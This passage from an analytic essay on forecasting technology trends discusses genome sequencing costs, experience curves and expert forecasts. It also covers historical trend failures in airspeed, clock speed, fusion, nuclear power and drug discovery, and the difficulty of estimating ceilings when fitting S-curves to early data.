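| 2024 (maker's claim) | $200 | $0.50 |
| October 2026 (maker's claim) | $60 | $0.09 |

The forecast did well for two years and then failed badly. By May 2022, the last month in the institute's series, the price had fallen about ninefold, or about 11-fold after adjusting for inflation. The median forecast for that date was a fall of about 1,350-fold. The result was still inside the very wide 95% range, which started at about 1.2-fold, but it was among the slowest tenth of outcomes under the plain random walk. Someone who had used only the median would have budgeted less than a hundredth of the money needed.

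The last two prices are less comparable because they come from companies that sell the machines. Front Line Genomics, a trade publication, reports that the market leader, Illumina, claimed a $200 genome as of 2024. Ultima Genomics (2026) attributes its $60 genome to new consumables, the chemicals and wafers used up in each run. The institute's figure also covered labour, overheads and the machines, whose cost was spread over three years. Ultima Genomics (2026) said in an earlier announcement that its larger machine costs $1.25 million and can sequence 60,000 genomes a year. Over three years at full capacity, that adds only about $7 per genome, although few laboratories are likely to keep such a machine full. Human Longevity (2026) charges customers far more, $599 for a genome with an interpretation of the results.

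Even NHGRI's own series is less uniform than its smooth chart makes it look. For most of the period, the institute calculated the cost of a genome from the cost of a million letters of raw DNA, rather than recording the price of real human genomes. It assumed that a laboratory reads every letter six times on the old machines and 30 times on the new ones, whose fragments are shorter. Between 2001 and 2022 the cost of raw DNA fell about 880,000-fold and the cost of a genome about 170,000-fold. The fivefold difference comes from the extra reading. NHGRI also excludes quality control and most of the analysis from its figures, and since 2008 it has assumed that laboratories can align the fragments against an existing reference genome.

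Sequencing shows a weakness in the random-walk model, which assumes that yearly changes scatter around one constant drift. Sequencing costs instead fell in steps, dropping sharply when a new machine arrived and then changing little for a while. One of the 12 years used to estimate the drift accounted for almost a third of the total logarithmic fall. That drop raised both the estimated drift and the estimated volatility, which may be part of why the two are related across technologies. A forecaster who sees a fast average should check how many separate events produced it, because another such event may not arrive on schedule.

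### Would another method do better?

An exponential trend models progress as a function of time. Experience curves, also called Wright's law after a 1936 study of aircraft, use cumulative production instead. They predict that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and a unit costs $100 once 1,000 have been made, it will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

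Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 products using the same kind of hindcast. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production, x:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = ω[x(t) − x(t − 1)] + shock

They found that the two methods forecast about equally well, because production of most products grew steadily. When cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the equation becomes a random walk with a drift of ωr, so the experience curve and the exponential trend give the same forecast. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and the logarithm of production rises by 0.30 a year, the drift is about −0.10, the same as for solar modules.

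The two methods give different forecasts when production growth changes. If production growth in that example slowed to 0.10 a year, the experience curve would predict cost falls of about 3% a year, while the time trend would still predict about 10%. This makes experience curves more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. But using them this way assumes that production drives cost, and some of the influence surely runs the other way, since people buy more of a technology as it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also used the true figures for future production in their hindcasts. A real forecaster has to predict production too, and Farmer and Lafond thought it more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend. Most proposed treatments for strong enhancement have never been produced, so they have no experience curve to extend.

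Experts have a poor forecasting record, though they could in principle do better than either formula because they know about the next machine or obstacle. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with too many results outside the ranges they gave. According to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

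In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with ranges that experts had given in earlier years and with forecasts from the same years by two models, Moore's law and Wright's law. The models' ranges contained the actual costs more often, and their medians were closer. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again mostly narrower than the models'.

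Every method in that study underestimated progress for almost every technology, the opposite of what happened with sequencing. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies are in one sector and affected by many of the same events, so this is weak evidence that models are generally too cautious. Still, it suggests that forecasts can err in either direction, and that a set of them can all miss in the same direction when something outside the model changes.

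### The chance that one technology overtakes another

Given a range of forecast costs for each of two technologies, one can calculate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than the other by a given date. Farmer and Lafond did this for solar modules, S, and an imaginary competitor, C, that starts at a third of the price and does not improve. Solar is cheaper whenever D, the logarithm of C's cost minus the logarithm of S's cost, is above zero.

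At the start D is −ln 3, or −1.10. After τ years its expected value is:

D(0) + τ(μ_C − μ_S)

If the two technologies have independent shocks, the variances of their forecast errors add. In the plain version, with equally long records, the variance of D is:

(K_S² + K_C²)(τ + τ²/m)

The probability that solar is cheaper is the area above zero under a bell curve with this mean and variance. This equals Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

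Solar gains 0.10 a year on its competitor, so the expected costs cross after 11 years. The probability that solar is cheaper is then 50%, whatever the volatilities, which determine how quickly the probability changes around that date. If the competitor's volatility is 0.10 and θ is 0.63, the probability is about 15% after five years and 74% after 20. It never reaches 100%, because the estimated drifts might be wrong. If each drift is estimated from 33 yearly changes, the probability levels off at about 99%.

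A calculation like this for enhanced people and AI would be very useful, but most of the inputs do not exist. D needs a shared unit, which IQ points and benchmark scores lack, so nobody can state the starting gap or the difference in drift. There is also no yearly record of what it costs to raise adult intelligence by a given amount, which would be needed to estimate a drift and a volatility. The price of sequencing cannot replace that record, because it is as poor a measure of ability as it was of health.

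The assumption of independence would also fail, because AI that speeds up biology would help enhancement, and enhanced researchers might speed up AI. If progress in one tends to come with progress in the other, the gap between them varies less than the formula assumes, and the lagging technology is less likely to overtake the leader. The formula also gives the chance that S is ahead on a particular date, which is not quite what matters in a race. Someone hoping for enhanced people before very capable AI needs to know which technology will cross a threshold first, even if the other overtakes it a year later.

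The method could work for a countable task that has a price both when a human team does it and when machines do it, such as a specified piece of research, but the forecaster would need many years of data on both prices.

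## When did exponential forecasts fail, and why?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their cost records contain clear breaks in trend, but they let the breaks widen the error ranges rather than model them. That works for an average technology. Anyone relying on one particular trend also needs to know what causes a bend (a lasting fall in its growth rate) and whether people could have foreseen it. Individual cases are better for studying those questions. The five below are famous partly because the forecasts missed so badly, so they cannot show how often trends fail.

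### Airspeed

The official airspeed record rose from 171 mph in 1920 to 2,070 mph in 1965, or about 5.5% a year. Propeller aircraft raised it to 469 mph by 1939, and jets passed that in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record grew by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from 1956 to 1965. An SR-71, a US reconnaissance jet, set the current record of 2,193 mph in July 1976. If the record had kept growing at its 1920 to 1965 rate, it would now be about 60,000 mph, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

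*How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from a 1961 essay by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, plots the speed of travel from a walker at 4 mph in 30,000 BC through horses, ships, trains and aircraft to rockets. Stine saw that each vehicle's speed levelled off and a new vehicle then took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper, even on a logarithmic scale. He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this forecast was too cautious.

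An exponential curve never reaches infinity, however long it runs. Stine's curve behaved more like a hyperbola:

v = A/(T − t)

On a hyperbolic curve, speed doubles each time the number of years left before date T halves, so fitting the curve assumes that speed becomes infinite at T. Extending Kurzweil's charts that use a logarithmic time axis has the same problem.

By Stine's account, US Air Force officers extrapolated the speed curve in 1953 and correctly predicted that orbital velocity would be reached in late 1957, when Sputnik was launched. But in 1982 the crewed speed record was still the 24,791 mph that Apollo 10 reached in 1969. The writer Damien Broderick objected that Stine had joined four or five unrelated histories (Broderick (1997), in *STINE*). On Stine's energy curve, each person would have had energy equal to the sun's output by 1981. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, still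 credits Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computer power, which he had extrapolated in the same way.

Flying faster did get physically harder. Above the speed of sound, shock waves waste fuel, and at three times the speed of sound (Mach 3) the air heats an aircraft's skin to over 600°F, too hot for aluminium. Lockheed built the SR-71 from titanium so hard that a drill bit wore out after seventeen holes. But these problems were soluble, and Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* traces the end of the trend to three government decisions:

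- In 1959 the White House cut a planned fleet of 62 Mach 3 bombers, the B-70, to a single prototype, because missiles could do the same job.
- In the mid-1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to spend the money that Congress had voted for a fighter version of the SR-71. He thought cheaper, slower fighters were good enough.
- In 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against a supersonic airliner. An airline chairman had warned that one night flight from New York to California would wake ten million people with its sonic boom.

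Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, argues that the stall in aircraft speed records after 1976 was predictable. It says a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist that no country would pay for anything better. The economic explanation is stronger, because faster aircraft had already flown. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed test vehicle, reached Mach 4.31 in the 1950s, and the X-15 rocket plane carried a pilot at 4,520 mph in 1967. The 1976 record didn't strain the SR-71, which normally flew at Mach 3.2, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History*. A former pilot quoted by 19FortyFive put its limit at about Mach 3.55.

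Some of the obstacles were public knowledge early on. *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists' advice to the US government, notes that officials already recognised the problems of sonic boom and engine noise when President Kennedy approved the airliner in 1963. Yet Romberg, an engineer at Boeing, expected supersonic aircraft to carry most long-haul traffic. British planners estimated in 1959 that the market might support 150 to 500 of them, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The Air Force had expected to replace its subsonic B-52 bomber by about 1965, and later to replace that successor too, but the B-52 is still flying.

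### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, or billions per second). In 1989, Intel extended 20 years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 0.25 GHz, as Gelsinger (2001) recalls in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*. The Pentium 4, released in 2000, ran at 1.5 GHz. Because that forecast had been far too low, Intel had reason to make a bolder one. In 2001, Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief technology officer, predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform a trillion operations per second.

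Intel's forecasts of clock speed varied, but all were too high. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reports a forecast of 10 GHz by 2005, on less than one volt. In March 2002 Gelsinger said at a trade show that the typical desktop computer would reach 30 GHz by 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). In another speech, reported by IT World Canada, he predicted 15 GHz instead. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 GHz at the end of 2004, and its fastest of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts. Clock speed had doubled about every two years in the 1990s, but it grew by only about 2.5% a year from 2004 to 2024.

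The cause was heat. A switching transistor uses power roughly in proportion to

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed what happens if engineers shrink everything together. Suppose each length falls to 0.7 of its old value. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.49 ÷ 0.7, or 0.49 of what it was. Since the transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

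This "Dennard scaling" requires the voltage to keep falling, but at low voltages transistors no longer switch off completely, and the leaking current wastes power. By about 2005 the voltage had stopped falling, at around one volt. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinking step halves each transistor's area but leaves its power unchanged, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Intel's 10 GHz forecast had assumed that the voltage would keep falling.

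Gelsinger foresaw the power problem in his 2001 paper but still predicted speeds of 20 to 30 GHz. He calculated that processors would soon need an impossible amount of power if existing trends continued, and wrote that "business as usual" would not work. He also proposed the eventual solution, which was to put several processors on one chip. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reports that Intel expected 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade, but also warned that chips made with conventional transistors might one day rival the surface of the sun in heat.

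More cautious forecasts were more accurate, but only for a while. Design & Reuse reported that the chip industry's joint 1999 roadmap forecast clock speeds of 3.5 GHz in 2004 and 4.15 GHz in 2005. Those figures were nearly right, but extending the same growth rate for five more years gives almost 10 GHz in 2010, when fast desktop chips ran at about 3.5 GHz. By September 2004, Intel had changed course and was promoting chips with two or more processors, as its *Keynote Transcript* shows.

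### Fusion

Fusion power would come from joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to be dense, hot and well insulated at once, so physicists track the triple product, which is density times temperature times the time the fuel holds its heat. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compiles the values that experiments have achieved and explains the Lawson criterion, which relates these quantities to Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel.

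The best triple product in tokamaks, which hold the fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field, rose about 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. It doubled every two years and a little more, as fast as Moore's law, and then stalled. The Japanese machine JT-60U set the triple-product record in the 1990s, and in 1997 the European machine JET briefly produced about two-thirds as much fusion power as its heaters supplied. No magnetic machine had beaten either mark by the mid-2020s.

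Stine wrote in 1961 that fusion would probably be commercial "within a matter of years". In the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, the US Congress set a more cautious goal of a working demonstration plant by the end of the century, but that goal was also missed.

The cause of the stall was more economic than physical. Larger tokamaks hold heat better, so much of the progress had come from building bigger machines. Sustaining an exponential trend that way requires funding to grow exponentially too. The next machine needed an international consortium. The partners in ITER, under construction in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to switch it on in 2016. They now expect research operations to begin in 2034, at a cost of more than €20 billion. Congress never funded the programme its own act described, and in 1996 it cut the US fusion budget by about a third.

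Progress resumed by another route, laser fusion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which crushes a fuel pellet with lasers, released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In 2025 it released about four times as much energy as the lasers delivered. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), an update to their first paper, added a chart of energy gain by date. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so the facility is still far from producing net power. Wurzel and Hsu had warned in the first paper that the Lawson criterion is only one of many equally important factors in whether fusion becomes commercial.

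### Nuclear electricity

Forecasters of US nuclear power made a different mistake by predicting low costs even though recorded costs were rising. The factor-of-three error that Farmer and Lafond mention comes from a 2009 study by Mark Cooper, and it is consistent with government figures. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, the Congressional Budget Office (2008) found that the final construction costs of 75 US plants begun between 1966 and 1977 averaged about three times the estimates. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their estimates, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times theirs, so the estimates got worse while evidence of their bias accumulated.

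Forecasts of the number of nuclear plants failed too. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country ended up with about 100.

Regulation was a large part of the cause. Regulators changed safety rules while nuclear plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders had to redo finished work. High interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. Utilities also ordered plants of many different designs, which limited what builders could learn from one project and apply to the next. Demand for electricity grew far more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than planners had assumed. South Korea, which built a few standard designs repeatedly, reported falling construction costs over several decades, which suggests that rising costs were not inevitable.

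The bias continued after the period that Cooper studied. Farmer and Lafond's chart of nuclear prices includes the contract for Hinkley Point C, an English nuclear plant that was due to open in 2023. In January 2024 its builder, EDF, moved the opening to between 2029 and 2031 and raised its cost estimate from £18 billion to between £31 billion and £35 billion (all in 2015 prices).

Extrapolating from past costs would have been more accurate than the official forecasts for most of this period. Forecasters wrongly assumed that nuclear power would get cheaper with practice because other technologies had.

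### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, output per dollar fell exponentially even as the tools improved exponentially. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They named this trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Bloom and colleagues found a smaller fall because they covered different years and adjusted for researchers' pay.

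Over the same decades, Scannell and colleagues estimate, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. The hours of work needed to determine a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography fell by a factor of at least 1,000. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

*A Revolution in R&D*, a 2001 report by the Boston Consulting Group, extrapolated from the tools of genomics to the cost of developing drugs. It put that cost at $880 million per drug and estimated that genomics could save about $300 million and two years. Costs rose instead, according to later estimates by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, which include failed drugs and the cost of capital. In 2013 dollars, the cost per approved drug was about $1.0 billion for drugs first tested in people between 1983 and 1994, and $2.6 billion for those first tested between 1995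 and 2007.

Faster laboratory work alone would leave most of the cost of a new drug in place. Of the $2.6 billion, about $1.1 billion covers work before the first human test, so a drug would still cost about $1.5 billion even if better tools made all of that work free and instantaneous. To save more, the tools would have to pick better drugs, since only about 12% of those that enter human testing win approval. Screening 100 times as many molecules with a misleading test in mice mostly finds more molecules that work in mice. Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled this in *When Quality Beats Quantity* and found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and results in patients by 0.1 can matter as much as screening 10 or even 100 times faster.

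Scannell and colleagues offered four explanations for the decline:

- New drugs have to improve on old ones, which are often good and cheap. They compared this to a music business where every new song must beat the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free.
- Regulators raise safety standards after each scandal and rarely lower them.
- Companies added staff and money because they believed that more spending would bring more drugs.
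- Researchers overestimated how far screening against a single molecular target could predict effects in a whole patient.

The decline then stopped. US approvals averaged about 23 a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that approvals per dollar had also risen since 2010. It partly credited better evidence about which genes cause disease, so cheap sequencing may have helped after all, a decade or more later than forecasters expected in 2001. Companies also moved towards rare diseases, which now account for about half of approvals and for which regulators accept smaller trials. Counting approvals exaggerates the recovery, because a drug for 2,000 patients counts as much as one for 20 million. The recovery has also reversed only a small part of the 80-fold fall in approvals per dollar.

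Of the five cases, this one is the most relevant to biological enhancement. A drug or gene therapy meant to raise intelligence would have to go through human trials, probably stricter than usual, because regulators accept less risk for healthy people than for sick ones. Animal testing would also be less informative, because mice are a worse model of human reasoning than of human cholesterol. Embryo selection is a partial exception, since it doesn't require a new drug.

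### What stopped the trends, and who could have known

Each trend failed for several reasons. The table gives the one that seems to have mattered most, though that choice is open to dispute.

| Case | Main cause | Other causes | Warning available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | Lack of demand | Regulation of noise; heat and drag | Missiles and sonic booms, by about 1960 |
| Clock speed | Physical limit | None of similar weight | Intel's own power calculations, 2001 |
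| Fusion | Unsustainable growth of inputs | Metric apart from the goal | Size and price of the next machine, by the 1980s |
| Nuclear electricity | Regulation | Slower demand; varied designs | Overruns on earlier plants, by the early 1970s |
| Drug discovery | Metric apart from the goal | Regulation; growth of inputs | Fewer approvals per dollar, for decades |

Physical limits are the easiest to foresee, because engineers can calculate them. But Gelsinger's paper shows that a forecaster can do the calculation correctly and still trust the trend, presumably because engineers had overcome earlier obstacles. Forecasters can also calculate limits on the growth of inputs. If each machine costs several times as much as the last, they can work out when the price will exceed any plausible budget.

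To judge whether demand will last, a forecaster has to ask who would pay for the next doubling. In 1956 military pilots plainly wanted faster aircraft. By 1960 a defence planner could see that missiles were faster still, but could not have learned this from the record of aircraft speeds. Regulation is harder to predict because it often follows accidents. Nobody could have predicted when the Three Mile Island accident would happen, but a utility that had watched its neighbour's plant cost twice its estimate already had reason to doubt that nuclear construction would keep growing.

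A metric that no longer tracks its goal should be the easiest problem to spot, because doing so only requires measuring the goal as well. Anyone could have counted drug approvals in 2001. The consultants relied on the tools because the tools were what had changed, and they may have reasoned that the benefits were merely late, which was partly true.

All these warnings look clearer in hindsight. People also warned of obstacles that engineers later overcame, and Gelsinger's paper was wrong about clock speed but right that transistor density would keep growing for at least a decade. A warning is a reason to widen a forecast's range and check the mechanism behind the trend, but it rarely shows when the trend will end.

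### Did it matter that clock speed stalled?

Defenders of exponential forecasts can fairly reply that computing kept advancing after clock speed stalled. In June 2008 the chip maker AMD released a $199 graphics card, the Radeon HD 4850, whose chip had 956 million transistors and could perform a trillion operations per second. Those figures almost exactly matched two of Gelsinger's three forecasts for 2010. The chip ran at 0.625 GHz, about a fortieth of the clock speed he expected, and reached a trillion operations per second by running 800 small arithmetic units at once. Forecasters were badly wrong only if they measured progress by clock speed rather than by operations per second.

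The substitution worked because graphics consists of many small calculations that don't depend on one another, as do the neural networks behind today's AI. Other programs gained much less. If a fraction p of a task can run in parallel on N processors, Amdahl's law (after the computer architect Gene Amdahl) gives the gain in speed:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

If 95% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times faster than one processor, and a million are hardly any faster than a thousand, because the remaining 5% still has to run in order.

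The reply also applies to some of the other cases. Missiles and satellites took over the work of fast bombers and spy planes, which is a large part of why those aircraft lost their funding. The National Interest's *Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird* reports that the Air Force cited better satellites, Soviet missiles and cost when it retired the plane in 1990. Airline passengers, however, got no substitute for faster planes. Solar power has fallen in price as people once expected nuclear power to, but the panels generate electricity only while the sun shines. Lasers got fusion past the point where tokamaks had stalled, but only after 25 years and without producing net electricity.

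The difference was whether another method could avoid the bottleneck. Drug developers sped up almost every step except learning what a drug does to a person, and that step limited how fast they could develop drugs. Running many trials at once yields more results per year, but it doesn't shorten a trial that follows its patients for five years.

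## Can early data show when growth will slow?

In all five failures, the useful warnings came from outside the trend, such as a calculation of heat, the price of the next machine or the arrival of missiles. Some forecasters hope to manage without that kind of knowledge by fitting an S-curve to the record so far and reading off where it will level out.

The standard S-curve, the logistic curve, is the solution of this equation:

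y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the growing quantity, such as the number of phones in use, and y′ is the amount it grows per year. L is the ceiling, and k is the proportional growth rate y would have without a ceiling. The term in brackets lowers that rate as y approaches L. When y is 1% of L, the term equals 0.99, so the equation is almost y′ = ky, whose solution is the exponential curve y = Ce^(kt), where C is the starting value. At 10% of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate, y′/y, is still 90% of k. It falls to half of k at the inflection point, where y = L/2, and to zero at the ceiling.

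In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue that early data determine the initial growth rate k but contain very little information about the ceiling L or the inflection point. Suppose k is 35% a year and the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, a forecaster has to notice that growth is 34.65% instead of 35%, without knowing beforehand that the full rate is 35%. After the inflection point, new data determine L much better than k.

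### Curves that match until they bend

A logistic curve has only three unknowns (k, L and the starting value), so three perfectly accurate measurements would determine it. But this works only if the brake really has the logistic form, in which it tightens in proportion to y. Sandberg and colleagues write the equation more generally as y′ = kH(y)y, where H is any brake that falls from 1 to 0 as y rises to the ceiling. One of their examples is:

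H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The brake equals the smaller of the two values. While y is below half the ceiling L, the brake is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half, the brake tightens steadily until growth stops at L. If several such curves have the same k and starting value but ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, they are identical until y reaches 0.25. Statisticians call such a ceiling unidentifiable, because even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish the curves.

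Processor clock speed behaved somewhat like this. Processors need a minimum of about one volt to work. This limit did little to slow the growth in clock speed while voltages were well above it, but then almost stopped that growth within a few years.

If a population is mixed, early data can also fail to show the ceiling on growth. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population made up of a small group and a large group with different immunity and incubation periods. The two simulations used different values for these traits, but their case counts matched for 18 days before diverging widely. The same problem arises with new products, because the first buyers are enthusiasts, and their behaviour may be little help in predicting how many other people will ever buy.

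Waiting for the inflection point does not always reveal the ceiling either. Another set of curves in the paper is identical up to an inflection at 0.5, after which the constraint on growth strengthens at different rates. Their ceilings range from 0.67 to 1.

### One record, three futures

Real data are noisy, so different curves can be indistinguishable in practice. The table shows three curves that start near 1 and grow by about 40% a year at first. Suppose a forecaster has seen only the first 15 years.

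| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 15 | 160 | 168 | 166 |
| 20 | 523 | 854 | 897 |
| 25 | 863 | 3,380 | 4,860 |
| 30 | 973 | 7,370 | 26,300 |

The first two curves are logistic, with k = 0.35 and k = 0.34, and the third is an exponential with a growth rate of 0.338. Through year 15, the second and third curves stay within 5% of the first. The second curve's ceiling is ten times as high as the first's, but its slightly lower growth rate offsets this over that period. Farmer and Lafond measured a volatility of 24% a year for transistor costs, and noise of that size would hide the difference between the curves.

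The curves then separate quickly. By year 20 the second is 63% above the first, and by year 30 it is more than seven times as high. Growth per year peaks just before year 20 on the first curve and in year 27 on the second. A forecaster who cares only about the date of the slowdown might accept that seven-year error. But for a technology that improves at 10% a year, as solar modules did, the same tenfold uncertainty about the ceiling would shift the peak by about 23 years.

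### What simulated forecasts found

Sandberg and colleagues tested how well a ceiling can be estimated from noisy data, using a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They took five evenly spaced points leading up to the inflection and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. They estimated the curve with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of possible values and reweights them by how well they explain the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 (standard deviation 0.14) when the method also had to estimate k, and 1.04 (standard deviation 0.19) when they supplied the true k. They warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger.

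Those averages make the task look easier than it is. The method initially treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the correct ceiling, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have given the right answer. In another respect the test was harsh, because the first three true values (0.007, 0.018 and 0.047) were all smaller than a typical error. Errors in technology data are more often proportional to the quantity being measured, which would make the early points more useful for estimating k.

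A much larger study tested how accuracy depends on how much of the curve a forecaster has seen. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) summarises some 35,000 fits to simulated data that Modis and Alain Debecker carried out. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) puts the confidence at 95%.) This is useful for planning a factory, but the data cover half the curve only once growth reaches the inflection point, when the slowdown is already well under way.

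Estimates are much less accurate earlier on. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reproduce a chart from their original study that shows fits to the first 20% of a curve. A fit with a 10% lower growth rate could have a ceiling up to twice as high, the same trade-off as in the table. Even when the data reach the midpoint, Debecker and Modis give typical errors of 20% for the ceiling but only 5% for the growth rate. They acknowledge that early data often fit very different ceilings, and that a forecast becomes less interesting as it becomes more reliable. In a section he wrote for *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Modis mentions some forecasters' stricter view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint.

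The 35,000 fits were also easier than real forecasting because both the simulated data and the fitted curves were logistic. A real forecaster has to choose the type of curve. In 1998 Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested whether the data could guide that choice, using simulated series whose true model they knew. They concluded, in a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification."

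The choice matters a good deal. A popular alternative to the logistic curve is the Gompertz curve, which slows more gradually:

y = L exp(−α e^(−βt))

Here α sets the starting value and β the speed. The Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point, where growth is fastest, at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. Two forecasters who agree that growth has just passed its peak will therefore disagree about how much growth remains if they use different curves. The ceiling is twice the present level on a logistic curve and 2.7 times the present level on a Gompertz curve.

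### Why fitted curves bend too soon

S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, since the inflection point is at half the ceiling. Because forecasts tend to share this mistake, averaging many of them can't be relied on to cancel it out, as it might if errors were equally likely in both directions.

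Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new data arrived. Until the real inflection around day 20, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward, staying close to the date of each forecast. A forecaster who kept updating would therefore have repeatedly announced that the slowdown was about to begin. They found the same pattern in real forecasts of COVID-19 and peak oil.

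They explain that when the ceiling is unknown, the current level is the only scale a forecaster has, so twice that level is in some ways a sensible guess. But a growing quantity is usually nowhere near half its ceiling. With k = 0.35, a logistic curve takes about 17 years to climb from 0.1% of its ceiling to 25%, then only six to get from 25% to 75%.

Modis accepts that every fitting program has this bias towards a low ceiling, and that noisier data make it worse. To compensate, he runs several fits that weight the data points differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error. That is fair for one forecast, but the error was in the direction of the bias.

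In the same 2007 article, Modis suggested that Microsoft might have filled about half of its niche, and he favoured a forecast from an S-curve fitted to its cumulative revenue. On such a curve, annual revenue peaks at the halfway point and then declines. But Microsoft's annual revenue rose from $51 billion in the year to June 2007 to $282 billion in the year to June 2025, about 3.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation. Modis allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it became "a different species". Its move into cloud computing might qualify, but an exception that broad makes the forecast hard to test.

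More data reduce the bias only slowly. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, found that standard methods can still underestimate the ceiling when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that the estimates vary widely. To correct for this, he simulates many records with a known ceiling, using the growth rate and the noise, which can be estimated from early data with little bias. He then measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short and adjusts the real estimate accordingly. The corrected curves for solar power and electric cars showed growth continuing for longer than the uncorrected ones did.

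As a simpler remedy, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. They make an exception for growth that meets strong resistance while it is still small, because the fitted ceiling may then be too high.

### Ceilings from outside the data

An independent estimate of the ceiling helps far more than a better fitting program. If a forecaster knows L and trusts the logistic shape, one recent measurement and the growth rate give the date of the inflection point:

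years until inflection = ln[(L − y)/y] ÷ k

In year 15 of the table, y is 160 on the first curve. With L = 1,000 and k = 0.35, the formula correctly gives 4.7 years. A forecaster who wrongly believed the ceiling was 10,000 would have expected to wait about 12 years.

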